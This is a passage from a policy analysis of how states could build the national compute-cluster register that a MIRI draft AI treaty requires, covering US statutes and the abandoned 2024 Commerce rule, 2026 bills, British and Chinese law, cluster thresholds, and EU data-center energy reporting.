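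The best recent support for a First Amendment compelled-speech objection is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined categories such as hate speech and extremism. The judges thought the state was forcing companies to take positions on contested political questions, which reporting the number of chips in a building doesn't do. A secret register is also easier to defend against this objection than a published one. In 2011 another appeals court upheld a duty on investment managers to disclose their holdings to the Securities and Exchange Commission, partly because the disclosures went to the agency and not the public.

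Finally, operators could argue that the government was taking their property without compensation. The Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets are property, in a dispute over test data that Monsanto, a pesticide maker, had given to the Environmental Protection Agency. Disclosing the data could be a taking if the statute had guaranteed secrecy when Monsanto filed them, but Monsanto had no claim if the statute had warned that the agency might disclose them. A successful claim would have brought the company money but would not have stopped the program.

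A firm promise of secrecy from Congress helps against the speech objection and makes companies more willing to file, but it also gives them a claim for compensation if the treaty body leaks their declarations. Congress could state in the statute that declarations will go to the treaty body, so that no company could later say it had expected otherwise.

None of these objections looks strong against a short hardware form, but they get stronger as the form gets longer. Article IV of the MIRI draft would have states hand over training code and data before a large run, and a company could argue with some force that these were its most valuable property. The draft also envisages moving small clusters into monitored buildings, which raises a much bigger property claim than any declaration.

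### Existing statutes

The chemical act passed 540 days after the treaty took effect, so a government facing a 120-day deadline would look first at the laws it already had. Several American statutes let agencies demand information from companies, but each lacks something a compute register would need.

| Statute | What the government can demand | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Reports from any person, to study whether industry can support national defense | Purposes unconnected with national defense |
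| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Records about controlled goods, including advanced chips, that go abroad | Chips that never leave the country |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Reports on dealings with a foreign interest, during a declared emergency | American clusters with American owners and customers |
| Census law | Compulsory answers to business surveys | Any use of one company's answers except for statistics |

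Under the census law, the Census Bureau could ask every business in the country how many AI chips it has and fine those that didn't reply. But it could not pass a company's answer to a treaty body, or even to the Commerce Department's own export officials.

Export law now lets the Commerce Department regulate some uses of American chips abroad. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on November 16, 2026, the department issued an interim rule to deal with a loophole through which Chinese developers had rented restricted chips in data centers outside China. Export law still doesn't cover a cluster in Ohio with American customers.

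### The Commerce Department's proposal of 2024

Congress passed the Defense Production Act during the Korean War so that the president could direct industry toward military needs. It is the only law the US government has used to make AI companies report.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, told the Commerce Secretary to require two kinds of reports under the Defense Production Act. Companies developing powerful AI models that could be dangerous had to describe their training, security and safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large cluster had to report its existence, location and computing power. The cluster reporting duty is the closest American policy has come to the register in the MIRI draft.

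On January 26, 2024, 88 days after the order, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to the model developers it had identified. On September 11, 317 days after the order, it proposed a permanent rule, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

The proposed rule required any "covered U.S. person" to notify the Bureau if they planned, within six months, to conduct a training run of more than 10^26 operations or to acquire a cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations a second, with links between its machines faster than 300 gigabits a second. The term meant citizens, permanent residents, organizations formed under American law (with their foreign branches) and individuals in the country.

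A company that decided in March to bring 120,000 H100s into service in September would have to email the Bureau by April 15, because each notice covered plans for the following six months. The Bureau would send back questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. It would then have 14 days to fix any incomplete answers and seven days to respond to any request for clarification. Further notices would be due on July 15, October 15 and January 15. If the company had nothing more to report, it would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop writing.

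The Bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies were over the thresholds and would together spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or two months' work for one person. The burden was small because the threshold of 10^20 operations a second was very high. At half precision, that is about 100,000 H100-equivalents, more than 6,000 times the MIRI draft's minimum.

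The proposal would also have made a poor treaty register for other reasons. The executive order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, but the text of the rule applied to "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one. Read literally, the rule required no report from a company that had finished building before it took effect and planned nothing new, whereas a treaty register has to include existing clusters. The order also called for each cluster's location and computing power, but the topics the rule listed for the Bureau's follow-up questions were all about models. The list was open-ended, so the Bureau could have asked about location, but a company reading the rule would not have known to expect this.

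#### The legal basis

Section 705 of the Defense Production Act lets the president obtain from "any person" the reports necessary or appropriate to administer the act. This expressly includes information for studies of whether American industry can support the national defense. President Obama delegated the power to the Commerce Department in 2012, and the department passed it on to the Bureau, which regularly uses it to survey military suppliers about production, staff and finances.

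The Bureau reasoned that makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software increasingly build AI into their products, and that the most capable models will improve those products, so the military needs American companies to produce such models. It concluded that the government has to know how many companies are developing these models, or have the hardware to do so, in order to decide whether to encourage them. It also concluded that the government needs the results of safety tests, because unreliable or insecure models would be dangerous in a weapon.

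The argument about hardware is convincing, because counting the clusters that could train a powerful model is much like counting the shipyards that could build a submarine. The argument about safety is weaker. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that the information would help ensure that models met "stringent standards for safety and reliability" and had limited risk of misuse. Those are the aims of a safety regulator, and Congress did not write the act to create one. The Bureau's reply was that the defense industry must be ready for adversaries who use the same models.

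Using the act to carry out a compute treaty would stretch its authority further. Its definition of national defense covers military and energy production, aid to foreign militaries, homeland security, stockpiling and space, but not verifying a treaty. The act is also meant to help industry supply more, while the MIRI draft is meant to hold back AI development. Government lawyers could still argue that the military needs to know how much computing power the country has, however the treaty uses the figure. But since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so the Bureau could not count on them accepting its interpretation.

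The act also forbids the government to publish or disclose what companies report unless the president finds that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. He would presumably need to make that finding before the government could send the register to a foreign treaty body. Most of the act, including the section on reports, expires unless Congress renews it, so a treaty of indefinite length should not rely on it for a reporting duty. The 2018 renewal ran only to September 30, 2025.

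#### The objections, and the end of the proposal

Industry complaints began with the executive order. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, attacked it as red tape that would keep new companies out of the market. Conservative critics argued that the president was using a wartime production law to regulate a peacetime industry that Congress had chosen not to regulate. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal the order.

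The legal complaint is serious, for the reasons above. The complaint about new companies doesn't apply to this rule, which reached at most 15 firms, all of them rich. Operators had better grounds to object to the details. A company would have had to reveal by ordinary email that it was about to acquire billions of dollars' worth of chips, information the Bureau described as "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store. The follow-up questions could cover any "other information" about safety or national security, so a lawyer would have trouble telling a client in advance what it would have to disclose.

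AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the rule as not final in mid-November 2024. The Bureau had not finished it when President Trump took office on January 20, 2025. He revoked Executive Order 14110 that day, and three days later told agencies to review everything they had done under it. The proposal went no further, and no court ruled on whether the Defense Production Act could support it.

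Trump revoked the instruction to collect reports but left the statute alone. If the act was in force, a later president could give the same instruction again without asking Congress, and could probably have the first answers within three months. This speed is the best argument for the method, since the chemical regulations took 975 days. But the survey went to a handful of well-known companies, and thousands of small owners would take longer to find. A treaty partner would also notice that the American duty to report lasted less than 15 months and that a president ended it with a signature. If other governments are supposed to trust the register, the duty to report must be written into a statute.

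### The bills of 2026

The FRONTIER Act, the most prominent of many AI bills in Congress in 2026, would not create a compute register. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would apply to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years and had more than $50 million in revenue would also have to register with a new Under Secretary of Commerce and undergo yearly audits.

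The duty falls on whoever trains the model. If a start-up trained such a model on rented chips, the act would cover the start-up but not the cloud provider, unless the provider also trained large models. The Under Secretary also could not adapt the act to a treaty by regulation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Under Secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it, and the MIRI draft begins supervision at 10^22 operations, 10,000 times below the act's threshold.

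The bill would still create an office in the Commerce Department with technical staff and a registry of AI companies, and Congress could later direct that office to cover clusters. The bill also defines a developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which shows that its drafters, from both parties, were willing to rely on the commerce power.

Other bills about developers have the same limit. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Secretary, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to keep a means of shutting down their systems, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers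 pushing?* (2026).

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar goes much further. It would ban superintelligence and let only federally chartered companies build advanced AI. Those companies would have to give regulators access to their facilities, systems and staff, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). This access would presumably include the companies' own data centers, so regulators could count the chips there, though only at chartered companies. The bill faced "long odds" in the Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

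A separate group of bills does reach the owners of buildings, but asks them about resources:

- Nanette Barragán and Don Beyer would have AI data centers above 50 megawatts report their environmental footprint every year, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes.
- Eugene Vindman's Data Center Oversight Act would require operators to disclose who owns a site and how much energy and water it uses, according to Edwards (2026), in *New bill would force large data centers to disclose power and water*.
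- The U.S. House of Representatives' *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act* (2026) would have the Commerce Department survey what data centers consume.

One set of bills covers who trains models and the other covers who uses electricity, but neither covers how many AI chips are in a building. An amendment of a line or two could add a chip count to Vindman's bill, which already covers ownership.

The Chip Security Act deals most directly with hardware. It would require makers of advanced chips to build in a way to check where exported chips are, and exporters to tell the Commerce Department if chips turn up somewhere they shouldn't be. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 lawmakers were trying to attach a version to the annual defense bill. The act would track only exported chips, so it would not count those in the United States.

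Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors must reintroduce them in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. Lau and colleagues also report that Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her reported changes concern state laws, incident reports and AI systems that help build other AI systems, so the new version would apparently put no duties on cluster owners either.

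### Britain

A British government with a majority could pass a law creating a compute register with little legal risk. British courts cannot strike down an act of Parliament. They can declare that an act violates the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects privacy and property, but the act stays in force until Parliament changes it. Britain also normally passes its implementing laws before it ratifies a treaty, as it did for the Chemical Weapons Convention, so an American-style delay between ratification and implementing law would be unlikely.

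Ministers have less power without a new act. The Statistics of Trade Act 1947 lets the government make businesses answer surveys, but it restricts disclosure of individual answers, much as American census law does. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers demand information when examining a takeover or a purchase of sensitive assets. AI, computing hardware and data infrastructure are among the sectors in which buyers must notify the government of some deals. A company that buys Nvidia chips and installs them in its own building would not normally come to the government's attention this way.

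The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, offered a better starting point. It brought data centers of 1 megawatt or more under cybersecurity regulation, or 10 megawatts if they served only their owner. A regulator would then know who ran each large site and could require information from its operator. The regulator would collect this information to keep the sites secure, so passing it to a treaty body would need further legislation.

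### China

China has fewer legal obstacles than either. Its constitution doesn't settle whether treaties apply directly, and in practice the government carries out arms control treaties through its own regulations. The State Council, China's cabinet, issued rules on controlled chemicals in December 1995, more than a year before China ratified the chemical convention. The State Council could do the same for compute clusters without a statute from the national legislature, and a company could not ask a Chinese court to strike the rules down as unconstitutional.

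The Chinese government already collects much of the information. Companies that rent out data-center space or cloud computing need a telecommunications license from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology or its provincial offices, and must file a report each year. Developers of large data centers must submit their projects for an energy review before building. The Statistics Law requires businesses to answer official surveys truthfully and on time. In 2023 the ministry and five other departments set a target of more than 300 exaflops (300 × 10^18 operations a second) of national computing power by 2025. The ministry publishes running totals, which almost certainly rely on figures from operators. A plan of May 2025 adds standard identifiers for computing resources, so that customers can find and rent spare capacity.

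All of this serves industrial policy and produces national totals, which don't show which building holds which chips. The totals also mix machines of different kinds and count operations at different levels of precision. A company that runs chips only for its own use may not need a telecommunications license. China would therefore still need a new rule asking operators for addresses, chip types and quantities, but it could write one quickly and already knows most of the companies that would have to report.

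Chinese companies might have a particular reason to leave chips off the form. Some of the Nvidia chips in China arrived in breach of American export controls, and an accurate register would show the United States how many there are and who has them. Chinese law can compel a company to declare such chips to Beijing, but whether Beijing would pass the entries on is a political question. A treaty could make sharing them easier by barring both governments from using the register to enforce their export controls.

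## Defining the cluster that must be declared

A declaration law has to specify what owners must count. A chemical company counts tonnes at a site, but for AI hardware the law could count chips, buildings, a company's whole fleet, training runs or clusters. The choice determines who must declare.

A company might own a fleet of 48 H100s, with 24 in Leeds and eight in each of three other cities. If the four sites work separately, its largest cluster has 24 chips, but if a fast network connects them, it has one cluster of 48. Under a statute that only required owners of "large AI computing resources" to register, the company could not be sure whether it had to, and a court would be reluctant to punish it for guessing wrong.

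The cluster is the best unit for a compute treaty to use because it is the hardware that can do one large job. Counting every chip instead would leave the fewest gaps, but it would put the owner of a single card on the register. Buildings are easy to find, and energy laws already use them, but one building may hold the chips of a dozen companies. A fleet total shows how much a company owns, but not where inspectors should go. A training run is an event that usually only the people running it know about. The cluster's weakness is that an engineer can change its boundaries by moving some cables or changing a software setting.

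### MIRI's definition

Scher and colleagues define a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips, or networked cluster, with a capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips form a networked cluster if they meet any one of three tests:

- they are in the same place
- the links between their separate machines add up to more than 25 gigabits a second
- they are networked to work on tasks together

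A cluster's capacity is the sum of its chips' speeds, so sixteen H100s at 990 trillion operations a second each have a capacity of 15,840 trillion, or about 1.6 × 10^16. The draft also gives the threshold in Total Processing Performance, a score used in American export rules, which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. With 8-bit numbers it works twice as fast but gets the same score (1,980 × 8 = 15,840), so an owner can't lower the score by choosing a different number format. Because 15,840 is both the score of one H100 and the speed, in trillions of operations a second, of sixteen, a legislator who confused the two would set the threshold wrong by a factor of 16.

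The Commerce Department's 2024 threshold of 10^20 operations a second was about 6,300 times higher. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) counted multiplying two numbers and adding a third as two operations, and it required companies to ignore sparsity, which lets chipmakers advertise higher speeds by skipping zeros. But it did not specify how many bits each number should have. About 50,500 H100s would reach the threshold in 8-bit operations, half as many as in 16-bit operations. A company with 70,000 could therefore have used the 16-bit count to argue that it was under the threshold, while the government used the 8-bit count to argue that it was over.

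The proposal excluded unconnected machines, but it treated machines as connected even if they were linked only through other machines. Neither definition is law.

MIRI's wording has two faults that a statute would have to fix. Read literally, "any set of AI chips" includes 17 H100s with different owners in different cities, which can't have been the intent. Also, Article II covers clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents and Article V exempts those of less than 16, so a cluster of exactly 16 is neither covered nor exempt. Two eight-chip H100 servers, a natural purchase for a small laboratory, would make a cluster of that size.

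### Hard cases

If three companies each rent space in the same building and install their own eight-chip H100 server, they form a covered cluster of 24 chips under the MIRI draft, even if they have never heard of each other. Scher and colleagues list "three eight-way H100 HGX servers residing in the same building" as an example, without mentioning owners or cables. There is a good reason to count the servers together, since a technician could connect them in an afternoon. But none of the companies could tell from its own records that it was part of a covered cluster. Only the landlord is likely to know how many servers are in the building. A later section returns to the question of who files.

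Both proposals measure what the hardware could do, so chips count even when they are switched off. Under the MIRI draft, a laboratory with 14 working H100s and three broken ones in a cupboard would be counted as having 17, and would need permission to sell the broken ones for parts. The same-place test also covers chips still in their boxes, so a distributor's warehouse would be a covered cluster, as would an airport freight shed storing a shipment overnight. A register of the national stock ought to include warehouses, but for chips in transit a statute would need a minimum stay or a separate rule for carriers.

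Long-distance links complicate the definition for both small and large operators. Suppose a company has nine H100s in each of two cities, joined by a 10-gigabit line. If the two sites work separately, they meet none of the tests for a cluster. If the company opens a third office with nine more chips and a 10-gigabit line to each of the others, the links add up to 30 gigabits, which exceeds the 25-gigabit threshold, and all 27 chips become one cluster, although no line has become faster. A big cloud provider's data centers exchange far more than 25 gigabits a second, so its worldwide fleet is arguably a single cluster. The register would still need an address for each group of chips, so the statute should require operators to file one entry per site and state which sites are linked.

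The 25-gigabit figure will probably matter less over time. Scher and colleagues chose it because it is faster than internet connections outside data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that low-bandwidth training methods are making it easier to spread a job over scattered hardware. MIRI's third test would cover such a job at any connection speed, but it depends on how the owner uses the chips, which an inspector can't see from the cabling.

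Gaming hardware can also exceed the threshold, because the draft's definition of AI chips may include hardware designed for other uses that people can effectively repurpose. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, counts as about a third of an H100, so an esports arena with 50 of them would have nearly 17 H100-equivalents. The arena's owner might exceed the threshold by accident, although Scher and colleagues are right that nobody would do so with a few old consoles. Exempting consumer cards would solve this but create a loophole, so a higher threshold for them might be a better compromise.

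Newer chips make the line easier to cross. The draft lists Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a single rack of 72 chips, as a covered cluster. By Nvidia's specifications, that rack comes to roughly 180 H100-equivalents. One eight-chip server with Nvidia's B200, the generation after the H100, comes to about 18, which is enough to pass the line. Passing it with H100s takes three eight-chip servers.

#### Splitting a fleet

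A company could keep 160 H100s in ten offices, 16 to an office, and have no covered cluster under Article II of the draft treaty. If the offices could share a job without losing speed, they would finish a training run of 10^24 operations, the draft's absolute limit, in about 73 days. Slow links between the offices would make the run take much longer.

The MIRI draft bars states from breaking up a covered cluster so that it no longer counts. Owners may leave small groups of chips outside declared buildings only if they don't network the chips into a larger cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for forbidden training. But a company that buys its chips in batches of 16 and ships each batch to a different office has not broken up a covered cluster. The draft leaves this case to states' "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales.

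Banking law offers a model for a stricter rule. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and must add together a customer's transactions on the same day. Splitting deposits to avoid the report is a crime. A compute statute could likewise apply its threshold to all the chips that one person or corporate group controls in the country. An owner with more than, say, 64 H100-equivalents in total would have to list every site, however small. The company with ten offices would have to file, but a hospital with two servers would not.

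### How the line affects the number of declarants

The table shows how much a cluster of each size could do and how many data centers might be that large. The times come from Scher and colleagues, who assume 8-bit arithmetic and chips running at half their maximum speed. The counts, which Koopmanschap and Barten use, are estimates by the researchers Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim.

| H100-equivalents | Operations a second | Days to reach 10^24 operations | Data centers above that size worldwide | Target for registration in MIRI's staged plan |
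|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10^20 | 0.1 | no estimate | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 10^19 | 1.2 | 335 to 1,325 | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 10^18 | 12 | roughly 1,325 to 30,000 | day 10 |
| 100 | 10^17 | 117 | 10,000 to 30,000 | day 100 |
| 16 | 1.6 × 10^16 | 731 | no estimate | year 2 |

The counts are only a rough guide to the number of declarants. They include data centers with no AI chips and leave out clusters in offices and laboratories, and Pilz and Heim probably missed many sites in China. Still, the number of sites grows quickly as the threshold falls. If a threshold of 16 produced 20,000 declarants, and each spent ten hours on each of four updates a year, the total would be 800,000 hours a year, compared with the 5,000 that the Commerce Department expected for its far higher threshold.

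A higher threshold is less burdensome but makes legal evasion easier. With a threshold of 1,000 H100s, a company could own 999 without declaring them and finish a run of 10^24 operations in 12 days. With a threshold of 100, the same run would take about four months, which is still practical. With a threshold of 16, it would take two years. If the treaty forbids runs above 10^24 operations, the threshold has to be well below 100, whatever the burden.

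A treaty with a looser training limit could set a higher threshold for declaring clusters. Proposals by Anthony Aguirre and by Andrea Miotti and his coauthors would forbid training runs only above 10^27 operations, and a cluster at Aguirre's threshold of 10^18 operations a second would need about 32 years to reach that total. Miotti's proposal would also ban clusters above 10^19 operations a second, and Aguirre's would ban those above 10^20.

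### MIRI's reasons for 16

Scher and colleagues set the threshold at 16 H100s mainly because of how long training takes on them. Sixteen H100s would need two years to reach the forbidden level, so cheating on undeclared chips would be impractical. They need only 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations, where supervision begins, so a small owner could easily do a training run that should have been reported. The drafters accept this because models trained at that scale have so far seemed harmless.

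The drafters also chose 16 to exempt hobbyists, who rarely own that many chips. Finally, a lower threshold would be harder to enforce. The same concern supports a threshold above 16, since the drafters themselves expect 16 to be "challenging" and say that finding clusters below 100 may be quite difficult.

The most serious objection to a threshold of 16 H100s is that, between 16 and 100, honest owners would bear the burden of filing while dishonest ones ran little risk of discovery. But a low threshold makes it much more work to hide a large number of chips. Somebody who wanted to hide 1,000 H100s by keeping each site within the limit would need 63 sites at a threshold of 16, but only ten at 100. More sites mean more leases and more employees who might talk. The low threshold therefore seems worth having, as long as nobody assumes the register lists every cluster between 16 and 100.

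In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, Omaar (2024) objected that computing thresholds may miss high-performing models and burden open-source projects. The burden objection is weak against the Commerce proposal, which covered only a few rich firms, but much stronger against a threshold of 16, which an open-source group with three donated servers would cross. The objection about missed models applies to both.

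#### Staged thresholds

An appendix to the MIRI draft sets out a timetable that starts with the largest clusters. Authorities would begin monitoring those above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. They would spend the next two years finding the rest. Scher and colleagues expect this to bring most chips under monitoring quickly, because a few very large sites hold most of them. Their estimate comes from fitting a statistical curve to data on large AI supercomputers, so it is least reliable for the smallest clusters.

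The stages apply only to the authorities' work. Under the appendix, all owners above the threshold of 16 must report to their own government on day 1. This fits awkwardly with Article V's 120-day deadline, because the first register would be missing many small clusters under the appendix's timetable.

A national law could also phase in the owners' duty to declare, starting with clusters above 10,000 chips. The national authority would then deal with perhaps a few hundred companies before it dealt with thousands, and could correct a bad form before most owners saw it. But owners of small clusters would have months to sell or scatter their chips. Requiring them to keep purchase records from the first day would reduce that risk with little burden.

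### Changing the number

The two proposals would probably move the threshold in opposite directions. The Commerce Department noted that more companies would cross its threshold as AI spread, and that updating it might limit how many had to report, which implies raising it. Scher and colleagues expect to lower theirs, perhaps to eight. Koopmanschap and Barten also argue that thresholds must fall as algorithms improve.

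No register could keep up for long with a threshold lowered to match algorithmic progress. If the threshold fell by a factor of three each year, in line with the estimate MIRI uses, it would go from 16 H100-equivalents to below two in two years. A single B200 is about 2.3 H100-equivalents, so the register would then cover individual chips.

Smaller changes are realistic, and the MIRI draft allows them. The head of the treaty body could immediately change the size at which a cluster is covered if waiting would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, approved it. The Chemical Weapons Convention also has a simplified procedure for technical changes. In November 2019, its members used this procedure to add the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020.

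A change in the treaty would not automatically change American law. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that decisions made by the members of the Montreal Protocol after the United States joined were not law that American courts could enforce. If Congress wrote the number 16 into a statute, only Congress could change it. If the statute instead adopted whatever number the treaty body sets, an operator could argue that Congress gave its lawmaking power to a foreign body.

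The safest course is for Congress to set a range for the threshold and let the Commerce Department choose the number by regulation. Ordinary rulemaking could be too slow in an emergency, because agencies normally have to wait 30 days after publishing a rule before it takes effect, unless they show good cause. An emergency change in the treaty could therefore expire on the day the American rule took effect. The statute could avoid this by letting the department adopt an emergency threshold immediately, between, say, eight and 100 H100-equivalents, and by giving newly covered owners a fixed number of days to file their declarations.

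## Energy reporting laws for data centers as a starting point

A government needs to know where the data centers are before it can send out a declaration form. Operators of large data centers in the European Union already file a yearly report giving each site's name, owner and power demand, and in November 2026 the United States proposed a similar form. Legislators wrote these rules because data centers use a lot of electricity and water, so the reports record power demand rather than the number of chips. A national authority with 120 days to compile a register would still find the list of sites useful.

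### The European database

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires member states to make data centers publish information about their energy performance. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details and applies directly to companies throughout the EU. It covers every data center whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. Installed equipment counts at its rated power even if it is idle, much as idle chips count under the MIRI draft. The directive exempts sites that serve only defense or civil protection.

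The operator reports on the previous calendar year by May 15 each year. The European Data Centre Association's *Energy Efficiency Directive* counts seven items to report about the site, 18 about energy and sustainability, two about computing and storage capacity, and four about data traffic. The site items include the data center's name, its municipality, the month it opened, and contact details for the owner and operator. A company with several data centers on one campus files a report for each.

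The reports reach the Commission in two steps, much as declarations would reach a treaty body. The Green Web Foundation's *What we've learned about the sustainability of datacentres in Europe* gives the example of an Irish data center that reports to the Irish regulator, which passes the report to the Commission. If a member state has no reporting scheme of its own, the operator enters the figures directly in the European database. The Commission can see every report, a member state can see those from its own territory, and the public can see only totals and averages.

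Colocation landlords, which rent out space, power and cooling to customers who install their own computers, must file for the whole building, and their customers have no duty to file. A landlord that lacks the customers' figures may collect them through what the regulation calls an "anonymous internal reporting mechanism". According to Inside Energy & Environment's *New Sustainability Reporting Requirements for Data Centers in the EU* (2024), a law firm's commentary, the anonymity protects confidentiality and prevents anti-competitive behavior, but the Commission had not yet explained how the mechanism should work. A treaty register would have to identify the customers, because inspectors would need to know whose chips were in which rack.

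The rules also let a landlord estimate the computing capacity of its new servers from those that account for 90% of their power demand. In a building with 2 megawatts of new servers, the landlord could leave 200 kilowatts unexamined, enough for roughly 200 H100s, or 12 times MIRI's threshold.

#### How many operators report

Only about a third of operators report, according to Digital Watch's *Cloud and AI growth fuels EU push for greener data centres*. The exact share is hard to know because it depends on an estimate of how many sites are above 500 kilowatts.

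The regulation took effect on June 6, 2024, and the first reports were due on September 15. Operators had 101 days, slightly less than the 120 that a state would have for its whole register under the MIRI draft, although they had known about the duty for about a year. Member states had until October 2025 to write most of the directive into national law, so many of them probably had no penalty in place for the first round. A compute law that set a filing date before a penalty could get a similar response.

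The Commission published its first analysis, *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability*, in July 2025, ten months after the first deadline. An annex gave the number of valid figures for each indicator. The technology industry has since cited the poor data to argue against further rules. DIGITALEUROPE (2026), a trade association, called it premature to set performance standards and asked for changes to the reporting regulation.

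The next revision of the EU rules would do little to help count chips. The European Commission (2026) drafted an energy label for data centers that would show each site's name, type, operator and location. The draft would amend the 2024 regulation but does not address the efficiency of the computers themselves, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026). In June 2026 the EU was still working on the label and planned to assess the need for minimum performance standards by 2027, according to Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand*.

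#### Germany's register

Germany's Energy Efficiency Act of November 2023 goes further than EU law. It covers data centers with an electrical connection of 300 kilowatts or more, and their operators report by March 31 to a federal register, which feeds the European database. The connection also powers the cooling, so a site at the threshold might have about 230 kilowatts of computers. The governing parties promised in their 2025 coalition agreement to cut the act back to what EU law requires, which would presumably raise the threshold to 500 kilowatts.

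Germany runs its own, stricter register and also supplies data to a common international one. A treaty could work the same way, leaving states free to register clusters smaller than the treaty requires.

### Energy fields and treaty fields

The table compares the register in MIRI's Article V with the closest fields in the European database. The last two rows list details that the MIRI register omits but a national authority would want.

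| Treaty register | Closest field in the EU report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Code for the municipality | The street address |
| Chip type | None | Everything |
| Number of chips | Total power demand of the equipment | Any count of chips |
| Serial numbers | None | Everything |
| Interconnects | Bandwidth into and out of the computer room | The links between chips inside it |
| Owner and operator | Names and contact details of both | Owners of equipment in rented space |
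| User | None | Everything |

An inspector could not find a data center from its municipality code alone, since Frankfurt has dozens of data centers and a single code. The site's name and the operator's contact details would usually be enough to find it, so location is the easiest gap to close.

The field for computing capacity is of little use for identifying AI clusters. Operators calculate it from SERT, a standard test of server performance that measures processors, memory and storage but makes no use of AI chips. The regulation also lets them look up the value by the part number of a server's central processor. A server with eight H100s would therefore score about the same as the same server without them.

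That field could still be a useful clue when combined with the power figure. An AI server draws about as much electricity as a rack of ordinary servers but contains only two ordinary processors, so a site that reports high power demand and little server capacity probably has AI chips. An analyst could use this to pick sites for a follow-up letter. It would work best for recent purchases, because operators must report capacity only for servers installed since the regulation took effect.

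The reports also come too late for arms control and average power demand over too long a period. Chips installed on January 2, 2026 first affect a report due on May 15, 2027, more than 16 months later, while MIRI's register would include them within 90 days. If a site's power demand changes during the year, the operator reports a weighted average. A company that had 1 megawatt of equipment until the end of November and 5 megawatts in December would report about 1.3 megawatts.

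### Converting power into chips

This table converts the thresholds in existing and proposed reporting rules into H100-equivalent chips at one kilowatt each, the rate Koopmanschap and Barten use.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Threshold | Rough H100-equivalents | Multiple of MIRI's 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German act | in force | 300 kW | up to 300 | up to 19 |
| EU regulation | in force | 500 kW | 500 | 31 |
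| US federal survey | proposed | 1 MW | 1,000 | 63 |
| Texas audit | one-time survey | 25 MW | 25,000 | 1,560 |
| H.R. 9183 | bill in Congress | 50 MW | 50,000 | 3,125 |

These are upper limits, because a 5-megawatt data center running a bank's ordinary servers may have no AI chips. The rules also measure power differently. The EU counts only the computers and related equipment, while the congressional bill uses the capacity or peak load of the whole facility, including cooling.

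The conversion changes with each generation of chips because newer ones do more computation per kilowatt. The next table uses Nvidia's figures for maximum power. Its last column gives the time needed for a training run of 10^24 operations, which is the ceiling in the MIRI draft. These times use the same assumptions about arithmetic and running speed as Scher and colleagues.

| Hardware | Maximum power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent | Capacity that fits under 500 kW | Days to reach 10^24 operations |
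|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip H100 server | 10.2 kW | 8 | 1.3 | about 390 | 30 |
| Eight-chip B200 server | 14.3 kW | 18 | 0.8 | about 610 | 19 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | about 120 kW | 180 | 0.7 | about 720 | 16 |

A company that stayed just below the EU threshold could therefore finish a forbidden training run in a month with H100s, and in about half that time with the newer racks. A register based on a fixed number of kilowatts would exempt more computing power as hardware improves, whereas MIRI's drafters expect to lower their own threshold.

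Legislators could keep a power threshold up to date by lowering it every year or two, but requiring operators to report their chips would be simpler. Power data is more useful for checking those reports. If a company declared 200 H100s in a room that drew 3 megawatts, the national authority would have good reason to ask what else the room contained.

### Surveys in the United States

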